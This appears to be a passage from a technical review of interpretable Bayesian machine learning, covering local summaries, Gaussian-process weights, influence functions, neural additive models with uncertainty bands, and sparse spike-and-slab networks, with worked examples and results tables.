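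A summary can also be local. Woody and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial census tracts in each of several areas and fitted a line to the model's predictions there. Population seemed to raise prices in the San Francisco Bay Area, where income mattered less than in Los Angeles or Fresno. The line usually fitted better in smaller areas, but it fitted Los Angeles County less well than the larger region around it. One weakness is that the artificial tracts' incomes and room numbers came from a distribution for the whole metropolitan area, regardless of location. A tract could combine an expensive neighbourhood's coordinates with a poor one's income, so the summary would partly describe places that don't exist.

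### Simplicity as a preference

Another way to get a readable model is to choose a prior that favours simple ones. Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, object that a prior should express beliefs about the data, whereas a wish for short decision trees is a preference of the reader. They put that preference into a decision made after fitting. For a posterior draw $\theta$ of the full model, they choose the simple model $\eta$ that minimises

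$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid z_s, \theta)\;\|\;p(y \mid z_s, \eta)\,\big] + \Omega(\eta) .$$

The first term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions at inputs $z_1, \dots, z_S$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by a fixed amount per leaf of a tree. With squared error in place of the divergence, this is much the same as Woody and colleagues' method.

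Afrabandpey and colleagues compared trees fitted to the predictions of a Bayesian model with trees fitted directly to the data, on seven datasets and over 50 runs. The trees fitted to the model predicted better at every size, except for three-leaf trees on one dataset. The difference was not significant for very small trees, which predicted badly either way. The trees fitted to the model probably did better because the model had already smoothed out much of the noise.

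These trees imitated the average of the posterior draws, so they don't provide a distribution of explanations. Fitting one tree per draw would provide one, but trees with different splits can't be averaged the way logistic regression coefficients can. Afrabandpey and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each of 20 draws from a dropout network that distinguishes the digits 3 and 8. Early in training, the draws differed on whether the upper loop of a digit indicated a 3 or an 8. After training, they differed mainly in how much weight they gave each part of the digit.

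### A mixture of readable hypotheses

Sometimes the simpler description is a list of rules. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a network with 30 million weights to imitate a Bayesian model of how people learn concepts, then fine-tuned it on people's actual answers. In one task, a person sees a few numbers produced by an unknown program and judges which other numbers it might produce. The Bayesian model considers 5,084 hypotheses, such as "multiples of 8" or "all numbers from 20 to 35". The fine-tuned network has no such list, so Lake and colleagues approximate its probability of answering "yes" to a number $x$ by

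$$f(x) \approx (1-\gamma)\sum_h w_h\,\mathbb{1}[h \text{ includes } x] + \frac{\gamma}{2} .$$

The weights $w_h$ are positive and add up to 1, a penalty concentrates them on a few hypotheses, and $\gamma$ absorbs random answers.

For the examples 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 8" a probability of 0.89. The mixture for the fine-tuned network gives that hypothesis a weight of 0.26, "ending in 8" 0.24 and "evens" 0.17, with the rest spread over other hypotheses. A person can partly check a prediction by adding the weights of the hypotheses that fit a number. Before the correction for random answers, these three hypotheses contribute 0.26 + 0.17 = 0.43 to the probability of "yes" for 16, and 0.24 + 0.17 = 0.41 for 18.

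To test the method, Lake and colleagues generated examples from known hypotheses and checked whether the right one received the largest weight. It did for 97.1% of the mathematical hypotheses but only 1.9% of the intervals. They had expected the low figure for intervals because neighbouring intervals make nearly the same predictions. In a separate task with logical rules, the method found the right rule 99.2% of the time, but only from a limited set of candidates.

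Both tests used the network before fine-tuning, when it had been trained to follow hypotheses on the list. They also excluded number examples that the Bayesian model could not classify correctly. The results therefore give little assurance about the fine-tuned network, which may have learned a rule that isn't on the list. In that case, the method would still return the best-fitting mixture of listed hypotheses, just as least squares can fit a line to data from $x^2$. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could miss new hypotheses.

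### A Gaussian process as a weighted sum of past outcomes

For a Gaussian process, the connection between a prediction and the training data is exact. Let $k(x, x')$ be the chosen similarity between two inputs, $K$ the table of similarities among the training inputs, $k_*$ the list of their similarities to a new input $x_*$, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. With a prior mean of zero and normal noise, the posterior mean and variance of the function at $x_*$ are

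$$m(x_*) = k_*^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y = \sum_i a_i(x_*)\, y_i ,$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

The prediction is a sum of the training outcomes $y_i$, each multiplied by a weight $a_i(x_*)$. The variance formula doesn't contain the outcomes, so if the similarity rule and the noise variance are fixed in advance, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie.

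With two training cases at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, a similarity of $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ and a noise variance of 0.25, the weights for a new case at $x = 0$ are 0.57 and −0.17. If both outcomes are 1, the prediction is 0.40, and if they are 1 and −1, it is 0.73. The variance is 0.68 in both cases, so conflicting outcomes don't make the model less certain. But software usually estimates the similarity rule and the noise from the outcomes, as Woody and colleagues did, so the outcomes affect the variance indirectly.

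The weight is negative because a high outcome at $x = 2$ suggests that the function is rising, which lowers the prediction at $x = 0$. A similar case therefore doesn't always pull the prediction towards its own outcome. A weight also depends on the other training cases, so two near-duplicates share the weight that one would have had alone. The formula is easy to state, but with ten thousand training cases the sum has ten thousand terms, too many for a person to work through.

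A neural network takes a similar form if one replaces it with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights $\hat w$:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; \hat w) + J(x)(w - \hat w) ,$$

where $J(x)$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Under the Laplace approximation, the outputs of this linearised network are normal, with variance $J(x) H^{-1} J(x)^{\top}$. For a numerical outcome with normal noise, and with a standard simplification of $H$ that ignores the network's own curvature, the result is a Gaussian process with similarity

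$$k(x, x') = \tau^2 J(x) J(x')^{\top} ,$$

where $\tau^2$ is the prior variance of each weight. The variance formula above then applies directly, and the mean is a weighted sum of adjusted training outcomes plus an offset.

Two patients count as similar here if the same changes to the weights would move both predictions in the same direction. The definition is clear, but for a network with 601 weights the similarity is a sum of 601 products, none of which has a medical meaning. The weights were also trained on the outcomes, so the outcomes affect the variance even when the noise and the prior are fixed, unlike in an ordinary Gaussian process.

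### What removing a case would change

The weights $a_i$ show how a Gaussian process uses each outcome. A related question is how a prediction would change if a case had never been in the training data. For linear regression with a noise variance of 1, the answer for the removed case's own prediction is exact:

$$f_{-i}(x_i) - f(x_i) = v_{-i}\,(f(x_i) - y_i) ,$$

where $f_{-i}$ is the model fitted without case $i$ and $v_{-i}$ is the variance of that model's prediction at $x_i$. In the earlier regression with 25 observations, the variance of the line's height at $x = 4$ is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and removing an observation there raises it to 0.25. If that observation lies 2 above the line, removing it lowers the prediction at $x = 4$ by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. An observation equally far above the line at $x = 0$ would lower its own prediction by only 0.08. A case has a large effect when the model both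 fits it badly and has little other information nearby.

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, extend this result to neural networks. A posterior is the prior multiplied by one likelihood factor for each training case, so removing a case means dividing by its factor. For certain standard distributions, including the normal, one can describe the posterior by parameters $\lambda$ for which this division becomes a subtraction. A network's likelihood factors don't have the required form, so Nickl and colleagues approximate each one using the gradient of that case's loss. The estimated effect of removing a set of cases $M$ is

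$$\lambda_{-M} - \lambda \approx \rho \sum_{j \in M} g_j(\lambda) ,$$

where $g_j$ is a rescaled version of the gradient (the natural gradient) and $\rho$ is the learning rate, which they often set to 1. The equation is exact for Bayesian linear regression. With a Laplace approximation, it gives the classical *influence function*, and the change in a case's own prediction is again roughly its variance multiplied by its error. This version uses the variance with the case still included, so in the regression example it would predict a change of 0.4 where the true change is 0.5.

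Nickl and colleagues compared these estimates with actual retraining on three datasets, each with a different network. They report that the estimates correlated well with the retraining results and roughly preserved the ranking of the examples. Most examples had almost no effect, and those with the largest effects often looked ambiguous or mislabelled, which makes the method promising for finding labelling errors. However, they compared each example's effect on its own prediction, which is easier to estimate than its effect on the prediction for a new patient. The choice of approximation also matters, because a version that ignored correlations between weights did badly in a related experiment that tried to predict test performance during training.

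An estimate of how removing a training case changes a prediction can also miss the case's effect on certainty. If the observation at $x = 4$ lay exactly on the line, removing it would leave the prediction unchanged but raise the variance from 0.20 to 0.25. The full memory-perturbation equation accounts for this because $\lambda$ describes both the centre and the spread of the posterior. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores training examples by the information lost when they are removed, with the aim of tracing epistemic uncertainty to missing data.

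### Influence without inverting a matrix

Classical influence functions require the inverse of $H$, which doesn't exist when a network has surplus units. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use samples from a posterior to avoid the inverse. Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on training case $i$ and $\phi(w)$ any quantity of interest, such as the loss on a new case. If $\beta_i$ is the weight that training gives to case $i$, normally 1, then

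$$\frac{\partial\, E[\phi(w)]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w), \phi(w)\big) .$$

Suppose the sampled networks that do well on one training photograph also tend to do well on a new one. The covariance of the two losses is then positive, so giving the training photograph more weight should lower the loss on the new one. Removing the training photograph reduces its weight $\beta_i$ from 1 to 0, so the predicted rise in the loss on the new photograph equals the covariance. This prediction is an extrapolation, because the formula is exact only for a very small change in $\beta_i$.

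Kreer and colleagues sample with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics and add a penalty that keeps the samples close to one trained network. To test the method, they retrained an image classifier with about two million weights on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and correlated the predicted losses with the actual ones. Bayesian influence did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical method, but took about five times as long. It was slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. On a language model with 14 million weights, it did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

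The case for the Bayesian version is stronger for large models, where it was up to a hundred times faster. But Kreer and colleagues could not feasibly retrain those models, so the evidence for its accuracy comes from other networks. The scores also depend on the sampling temperature and on how tightly the penalty constrains the samples, and there is no established way to choose either.

Even a perfect local estimate may differ from the result of retraining the network once. Because of the randomness between training runs that Jain and Bates measured, a single run without a patient may change a prediction for reasons unrelated to that patient. Averaging over many runs would help. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions computed from the final model also can't show when in training an example mattered. For instance, they can't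 separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

### Which questions each approach can answer

A regulator needs a posterior summary to find out whether predicted risk generally rises with age. If a hospital discovers that forty samples from one laboratory were mislabelled, it needs an estimate of what would change without them. Neither result can replace the other, because a coefficient on age doesn't identify the patients who influenced it, and a reader can't tell from a list of influential patients which of their features mattered.

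Summaries mislead mainly because they average over cases. A summary that explains 95% of the variation can still make large mistakes about a small group, as can a model with a low calibration error. These mistakes can stay hidden unless someone checks that group separately.

Lists of influential cases can also mislead readers by looking sensible. For a photograph of a terrier, Kreer and colleagues' method and EK-FAC both returned other terriers, but they might have returned the same photographs for a network that recognised terriers by the lawns behind them. Retraining tests wouldn't expose this problem, because the influence scores could be correct.

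An analyst can combine the two approaches by setting $\phi$ in the Bayesian influence formula to the slope of a linear summary. The covariance then estimates how much each training case affects that slope. For a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the slope of the mean prediction's linear summary is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Someone who doubts one patient's recorded outcome can therefore calculate exactly how much correcting it would change the reported effect of age.

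## Additive models that show each feature's effect with its uncertainty

The additive summary of the Californian house prices left out part of what the model did. If the model itself is additive, a plot of its parts leaves nothing out. An *additive model* predicts with a sum of separate functions of single features,

$$g(E[y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d) ,$$

where $g$ changes nothing for a numerical outcome and takes the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Linear regression is the special case in which every $f_j$ is a straight line.

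Suppose a model of disease risk has an intercept of −2, and a patient's values on its three curves are 0.8 for age, 0.5 for blood pressure and 0.3 for smoking. The log-odds add up to −0.4, a risk of 40%. A person could work this out with a ruler and three printed plots, so the model is simulatable as long as it has few curves. It is also decomposable, because the curve for age has its own meaning.

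In a *neural additive model* (NAM), which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, each curve is the output of a small neural network that receives only one feature. The weights of these networks are as hard to interpret as those of any other neural network, but readers don't need them, because a plot shows everything a one-input network computes over the plotted range. The plots don't provide algorithmic transparency, since training can still end at different solutions.

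### A band around each curve

Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, give every curve its own uncertainty. Their model, the LA-NAM, starts with a normal prior on the weights of each feature network, with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda_j$ for feature $j$. After training, it linearises each network and applies the Laplace approximation to each one separately. The posterior covariance of network $j$ is

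$$\Sigma_j = \Big( \sum_n \gamma_n\, J_j(x_{nj})^{\top} J_j(x_{nj}) + \lambda_j I \Big)^{-1} ,$$

where $J_j$ lists how fast the curve changes with each of its weights, and $\gamma_n$ measures how much case $n$ constrains the prediction ($1/\sigma^2$ if the noise is normal). All covariances between different networks are set to zero, which makes the full covariance matrix block-diagonal.

The variance of curve $j$ at a patient's value is then $J_j \Sigma_j J_j^{\top}$, and these variances add up to the variance of the sum. If the variances are 0.04 for age, 0.09 for blood pressure and 0.01 for smoking, the log-odds have a variance of 0.14, and the 95% interval for the risk is 24% to 58%. Blood pressure accounts for 64% of the variance. Bayesian linear regression gave the same kind of breakdown, which needs no separate method of uncertainty attribution.

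The LA-NAM also learns how much freedom each curve should have. It chooses each $\lambda_j$ to maximise an approximation to the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training outcomes averaged over the prior. This quantity rewards a good fit but penalises flexibility that the data don't call for. At the best value,

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_j} = \frac{\lVert \theta_j \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_j}{P} ,$$

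where $\theta_j$ holds the $P$ trained weights of network $j$. The prior variance equals the average, over those weights, of the squared weight plus its posterior variance. For a useless feature the weights are close to zero, and the posterior variance is always a little below the prior variance, so each update shrinks the prior further until the curve is flat. Bouchiat and colleagues tried this on 1,000 artificial observations with four features, one of which had no effect. An ordinary NAM drew a jagged curve for that feature, while the LA-NAM drew a flat one.

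An additive model can't represent an *interaction*, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. The LA-NAM therefore scores every pair of features after training and adds a joint network for each of the ten highest-scoring pairs. For the scoring, it fits a second Laplace approximation that does allow covariances, but only between one output multiplier per network. If $\rho$ is the posterior correlation between two multipliers, their mutual information is

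$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - \rho^2) .$$

This score seems to detect correlated features rather than interactions. With normal noise, $\rho$ depends mainly on how closely the two curves' outputs move together across the training cases. If the outcome is $x_1 x_2$ and the two features are independent with mean zero, both curves are flat, the correlation is about zero and the score misses the interaction. Two copies of the same feature, such as floor area, would score very highly without interacting.

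The selected pairs improved predictions, but on small problems the choice of pairs hardly matters. A dataset on yachts, for example, has six features and therefore only fifteen pairs, and the model uses ten of them. Bouchiat and colleagues also tried a selection rule based on the marginal likelihood, which did about as well as the score. A comparison with randomly chosen pairs would be more informative.

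### Additive models built from Gaussian processes

Replacing the feature networks with Gaussian processes restores algorithmic transparency. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, approximate each curve by a weighted sum of about 100 cosine waves whose frequencies and offsets are fixed before training. Only the weights $w$ remain to be learned, and for a numerical outcome they solve

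$$\Big( I + \sum_n \phi_n \phi_n^{\top} \Big)\, w = \sum_n y_n \phi_n ,$$

where $\phi_n$ holds the values of all the waves for case $n$. The solution is unique and doesn't depend on a random start. For FICO's credit data the model has 3,901 adjustable numbers, compared with about 262,000 in a NAM.

The equation is Bayesian linear regression on transformed features, with noise and prior variances of 1. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm returns only the weights, but under those assumptions the inverse of the matrix on the left is the exact posterior covariance of the weights. This covariance would give an uncertainty band for every curve, as well as the covariances between curves, which the LA-NAM discards. The modeller still has to choose how quickly each curve may vary.

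Additive Gaussian processes with interactions have an identifiability problem, because a function of two features can absorb the functions of each one. Lu and colleagues (2022) solved it by requiring the components to be orthogonal. Every component must average to zero over the distribution of any feature it uses. Suppose the true function is $x_1 x_2$, and the features are independent with mean 1 and variance 1. The only decomposition that meets the requirement is

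$$x_1 x_2 = 1 + (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1) .$$

Each of the last three terms has variance 1, so each feature alone accounts for a third of the variation and the interaction for the remaining third. Lu and colleagues rank the components by such shares, called Sobol indices.

AutoBNN, a forecasting tool that Google released in 2024, divides a prediction by pattern instead of by feature. *Extracting Barrier Distributions from Fusion Cross Sections* (Philip, 2025) explains that AutoBNN builds on the connection between wide networks and Gaussian processes. With suitable activation functions and priors, a BNN produces functions like those of a Gaussian process with a known similarity rule, such as a linear or a periodic one. AutoBNN adds and multiplies such networks. When it adds them, a user can plot the trend and the yearly cycle separately, each with its own spread.

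The individual weights inside each part still have no meaning, and the names of the parts can be misleading. For example, if sales data cover only January to June and rise throughout, an upward trend and the rising half of a yearly cycle fit equally well. Philip used AutoBNN on simulated measurements of nuclear fusion and found that it recovered the underlying curve more accurately at high energies than a Gaussian process did. This result supports the accuracy of the whole fit but doesn't show that its parts mean what their names suggest.

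### Testing the bands against known curves

A model's predictions can be well calibrated even when its uncertainty bands miss the true curves, because errors in different curves can cancel. Checking the bands requires data whose true curves are known. Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* for effects that build up over time, such as the effect of a hot day on deaths over the following weeks. Their model learns a surface $f(x, \ell)$ for each exposure, where $x$ is the level of the exposure and $\ell$ is the number of days since it occurred. Summing the surface over all the days gives a cumulative curve.

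They trained three models separately and calculated the variance of a curve as the average variance from a last-layer Laplace approximation plus the variance between the three fits. They then simulated 200 datasets of 5,000 days from each of four known surfaces and counted how often the 95% intervals from their model and four established ones contained the true value.

No model reached 95% coverage throughout. On the cumulative curve, the neural model came closest in 11 of 12 comparisons (four surfaces, each over the whole range, the middle and the extremes). Adding the variance between fits raised the neural model's coverage on every surface, so a band from the last layer of one network is probably too narrow. The LA-NAM includes the other layers, but its band also comes from a single trained network.

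The comparison may somewhat favour the neural model, because Helmersson and colleagues developed its design in preliminary simulations but took the other models' settings from earlier papers. The intervals are valid only point by point, so the band contains the whole curve less often than it contains any single point.

At extreme exposures, where data are scarce, the learned curves tend to flatten and understate real effects. On 4,638 days of temperatures and deaths in Chicago, the neural model had the narrowest intervals in the sparse cold range among the models fitted with a comparable likelihood. These narrow intervals may be justified, because the neural model had lower error at the extremes than the other models on three of the four simulated surfaces, but the true curve for Chicago is unknown.

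### How much accuracy the restriction costs

Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 essay, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, that choosing a readable model over an opaque one often sacrifices a negligible amount of accuracy. On tabular data with meaningful features, she writes, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well after proper data preparation. She reasons that if many different models fit equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. A readable model also helps analysts notice errors in the data, and correcting these can improve accuracy. Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations of opaque models, because an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

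Bouchiat and colleagues' results, shown in the table, allow a partial check by comparing a linear model, the LA-NAM, the LA-NAM with ten interactions, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and has no additive restriction. The upper nine rows give the typical size of the prediction error (root mean squared error, lower is better). The lower five give the chance, in percent, that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one (higher is better). Calibration errors are available only for the neural additive models.

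| Dataset (cases) | Linear | Additive | With 10 interactions | Unrestricted | Calibration error, additive | Calibration error, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy (392) | 3.18 | 2.77 | 2.72 | 2.96 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Concrete strength (1,030) | 10.50 | 6.27 | 5.80 | 4.94 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Building energy (768) | 2.84 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| Robot arm (8,192) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
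| Ship propulsion (11,934), error × 1,000 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.026 |
| Power plant (9,568) | 4.56 | 4.18 | 3.93 | 3.39 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Protein structure (45,730) | 5.19 | 4.94 | 4.58 | 4.09 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Wine quality (1,599) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Yacht resistance (308) | 9.09 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.105 | 0.111 |
| Credit approval (690) | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 0.099 | 0.084 |
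| Breast cancer (569) | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Heart disease (270) | 90.0 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| Radar signals (351) | 90.4 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 97.3 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| Parkinson's disease (195) | 90.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 0.136 | 0.111 |

On the concrete, building energy and yacht data, the additive model closes at least three quarters of the gap between the linear and the unrestricted model. On the robot arm data, it does no better than the linear model, and adding ten interactions closes less than a third of the gap. The position of a robot's hand depends on all its joint angles together, so a sum of separate effects describes it poorly. On the protein structure data, adding interactions closes only about half the gap.

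The five medical and other classification problems look more favourable to Rudin, but they are too small to settle the matter. On the heart data, the standard errors are between 1 and 3 percentage points, so a real loss of one point could easily go undetected. Intensive care records provide better evidence. For predicting deaths among 14,960 patients, the additive model scored 79.6, the version with ten interactions 80.2 and LightGBM 80.6, with standard errors of 0.1 or less. On a second set of 27,347 patients, the scores were 90.1, 90.1 and 90.7. The version with interactions therefore shows a small but real loss of roughly half a point compared with LightGBM.

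Adding interactions had no consistent effect on calibration, which improved on seven datasets and got worse on seven. On the yacht dataset, the prediction error halved while the calibration error rose slightly. The negative log-likelihood, which penalises both inaccurate and overconfident predictions, allows a comparison with the other models. By that measure, LightGBM beat the model with interactions on ten of the fourteen datasets.

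The Bayesian treatment also improved accuracy, though by less than the main comparison suggests. On the first set of intensive-care patients, an ordinary NAM scored 77.6, two points below the LA-NAM. With a different activation function it scored 79.0, only 0.6 points below. None of these comparisons includes an unrestricted BNN. Tree-based methods tend to beat neural networks on tabular data, so the additive model may lose even less accuracy relative to a BNN than relative to tree-based methods.

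Rudin's argument about tabular data doesn't carry over directly to images and text, because single pixels and words mean little on their own. Suppose an additive model has to detect an edge between two neighbouring pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1). Whatever its curves are,

$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0) .$$

The two cases with an edge therefore get the same average score as the two without. Text has the same problem. To rate "good" above "bad" but "not bad" above "not good", the model would have to give "good" both a higher and a lower score than "bad". Adding interactions between pairs of features would solve both examples, but a 28 by 28 pixel image has 306,936 pairs, and recognising an object usually takes many more than two pixels.

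### When an effect moves from one curve to another

Even on tabular data with few features, the curves can mislead if the features are correlated. The intensive-care records include blood bicarbonate and the anion gap, which is the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels. Low bicarbonate and a high anion gap both indicate a dangerous excess of acid. The LA-NAM attributed the risk to the anion gap, and its curve for bicarbonate was flat. When Bouchiat and colleagues removed the anion gap and retrained the model, predicted risk rose for patients with bicarbonate below 20 milliequivalents per litre.

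The flat curve meant that the model didn't need bicarbonate once it had the anion gap. A doctor could easily take it to mean that low bicarbonate is harmless, especially since a large $\lambda_j$ also narrows the band. The orthogonal Gaussian process kept both curves, which may be more informative but doesn't show how to divide the risk between the two features. Linear regression coefficients have the same problem.

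The LA-NAM's bands don't show this problem, although a band could. In the earlier regression with floor area listed twice, the exact posterior variance of each coefficient was 101/201, a standard deviation of 0.71. Treating the two coefficients separately, as the LA-NAM treats its curves, gives a variance of 1/101 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The resulting band is a seventh of its proper width because each coefficient's variance is calculated as if the other coefficient were known.

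Bouchiat and colleagues chose this separate treatment deliberately. Raising one curve by a constant and lowering another by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, and they didn't want the bands to include such shifts. This is reasonable because the shifts don't affect a curve's shape. But when features are correlated, the shape can also move from one curve to another, and the separate treatment hides that uncertainty too. Helmersson and colleagues tested their model on five exposures whose random variation had a correlation of 0.5, and it separated their effects fairly well. They caution that this doesn't establish how well it would work with stronger correlations.

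Interactions also make the model harder to read, because each pair of features needs a surface instead of a curve, and a second surface for its uncertainty. Ten features have 45 possible pairs, in addition to their ten curves, and the 39 features of the FICO data have 741. Including every pair doesn't guarantee better predictions. On the first set of intensive-care patients, the orthogonal Gaussian process scored 79.9 without interactions and 71.7 with all of them.

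Limiting the model to ten pairs keeps the number of plots manageable, but a feature's own curve may not show its whole effect if the feature also belongs to a pair. For example, the LA-NAM selected the pair of white blood cells and platelets, with a higher risk of death when the white cell count is high and the platelet count is low. A doctor who looks up a patient's values only on the two separate curves will get the wrong prediction.

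## Sparse networks, named concepts and graphs of named variables

An additive model is readable because its designer decides in advance which features may combine. A designer who wants to allow more combinations has to make the model readable another way, by using a network with very few connections, a layer of named concepts or a graph of named variables.

### Priors that switch connections off

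The usual Gaussian prior makes large weights improbable, but it never makes a weight exactly zero, so every input stays connected to every hidden unit. A *spike-and-slab* prior can remove connections. It gives each weight $w$ a switch $\gamma$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$p(w \mid \gamma) = \gamma\,\mathcal{N}(w; 0, \tau^2) + (1-\gamma)\,\delta_0(w), \qquad p(\gamma = 1) = \psi .$$

The spike $\delta_0$ puts all its probability on zero, and the slab is a normal distribution. Training gives each connection an *inclusion probability*, the posterior probability that its switch is on. The usual rule is to keep the connections whose inclusion probability is above one half.

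Weight symmetries complicate this rule. Suppose a network has 50 hidden units, the prior treats them all alike, and every plausible network uses age in exactly one of them. Under the exact posterior, the connection from age to each unit has an inclusion probability of 1/50, so the rule deletes all 50 connections. An approximate posterior usually covers only one ordering of the units, so one connection gets a probability near 1. The resulting diagram is readable only because the approximation ignores the other orderings. A direct connection from age to the output has no interchangeable copies, so its inclusion probability can be interpreted directly.

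The rule can also fail without symmetries. Suppose three hidden units have independent inclusion probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. The rule deletes all three, although the probability that none is needed is only 21%. *Neural Feature Governance* (Ekwe, Shako and Fokoué, 2026) avoids this by first finding the most probable number of active units, which here is one (43%), and then keeping that many of the highest-ranked units. The paper reports that this method kept as few as 8% of the units in a network for handwritten digits. But each remaining unit may combine many inputs, so removing units doesn't necessarily make the others easier to interpret.

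Other priors shrink weights without making them exactly zero. The horseshoe prior pulls most weights strongly towards zero but lets a few stay large. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give all the weights entering a hidden unit a shared budget of prior variance. With ten inputs, an even split gives each weight a tenth of the budget, but under their sparse settings one or two weights tend to get nearly all of it. They report competitive predictions with substantially fewer effective parameters, especially on fairly small datasets with correlated features. Because the small weights are not exactly zero, someone still has to choose a threshold below which a weight counts as absent.

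### Inputs that can skip layers

In a standard network, even a sparse one, every input has to pass through all the hidden layers, even if its effect is linear. Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, connect the inputs to every layer, including the output, and put a spike-and-slab prior on all the connections. Training can then remove an input or let it enter at any layer. If only direct connections from the inputs to the output remain, the model is a linear or logistic regression, and if no connections remain, it predicts the same value for every case.

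They also discard connections that do not lead to the output, such as one into a hidden unit whose own output is switched off. The remaining connections form *active paths*, each linking an input to the output.

The table shows results for the version that lets weights within a layer vary together, alongside a sparse Bayesian linear model and a BNN with a horseshoe prior. All figures are medians over ten runs.

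| Data | Weights before training | Weights left | Accuracy | Accuracy, linear model | Accuracy, horseshoe (weights left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, linear | 1,544 | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | – |
| Artificial, non-linear | 1,544 | 70.5 | 99.8% | 55.8% | – |
| Breast cancer | 5,580 | 4.5 | 96.5% | 98.2% | 93.0% (7) |
| Mouse proteins | 62,216 | 98.5 | 97.2% | 96.3% | 99.1% (542.5) |
| Facial expressions | 969,112 | 24 | 58.3% | 60.9% | 68.4% (3,370.5) |
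| Handwritten digits | 1,314,640 | 886.5 | 96.7% | 91.9% | 98.0% (29,342) |

Høyheim and colleagues report that their method reduces density by over 99% for small networks and over 99.9% for larger ones. Most of their tabulated results roughly support this, but the network for the non-linear artificial data kept almost 5% of its weights. Their headline result for handwritten digits, 97% accuracy with 935 weights, combines the best accuracy of the ten runs with the size of the largest network. The median network misclassifies about 330 of 10,000 digits, compared with 200 for the horseshoe network, which keeps 33 times as many weights.

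The model became linear on the breast cancer, mouse protein and facial expression data. This is probably right for breast cancer, where the linear model did about as well (the gap between 96.5% and 98.2% is one patient in a test set of 57). The linear fit is poor for facial expressions, where the horseshoe network was ten percentage points more accurate and adding convolutional layers to the input-skip model raised its accuracy to 75.1%. A model becoming linear is therefore weak evidence that the true relationship is linear. The result also depends on how training starts. Høyheim and colleagues write that starting with most connections switched on often gives denser networks that predict better.

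Sparsity had no consistent effect on calibration. The sparse network had a higher calibration error than the horseshoe network on breast cancer (0.155 compared with 0.053) and mouse proteins (0.053 compared with 0.005), but a lower one on the digits (0.005 compared with 0.010).

### Whether the surviving inputs are the right ones

The artificial data can test whether the method finds the true structure, because the outcome depended on $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not on $x_3$ or $x_4$. The input-skip model kept $x_1$ and $x_2$ in every run and never kept $x_4$. Høyheim and colleagues then made $x_3$ partly a copy of $x_1$. When $x_3$ was 90% $x_1$ (a correlation of about 0.99), the model also kept $x_3$ in every run. On the linear problem, the version in the table also kept $x_3$ when it was half $x_1$ (a correlation of about 0.71).

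Høyheim and colleagues write that, unlike their models, an ordinary network with a penalty on large weights struggles to identify the true inputs at higher correlations. On the non-linear problem, this holds for the half-and-half mixture, where the ordinary network kept $x_3$ in 60% of runs and the input-skip model never did, but with the 90% mixture both kept it every time. A doctor who sees an input in the final diagram can't conclude that the outcome depends on it, because it may just be a close copy of one that matters.

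The diagram also shows only one of the networks that are plausible under the posterior. It includes a connection with an inclusion probability of 0.51 but omits one with a probability of 0.49.

### How small is small enough

A person can follow the breast cancer network, because it multiplies four or five measurements by one weight each and adds the results. The digit network has 887 weights. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about two and a half hours to work through one image, and about ten days of nonstop work to average over a hundred sampled settings. Although 887 weights is a great improvement on 1.3 million, the network is still not simulatable in any useful sense.

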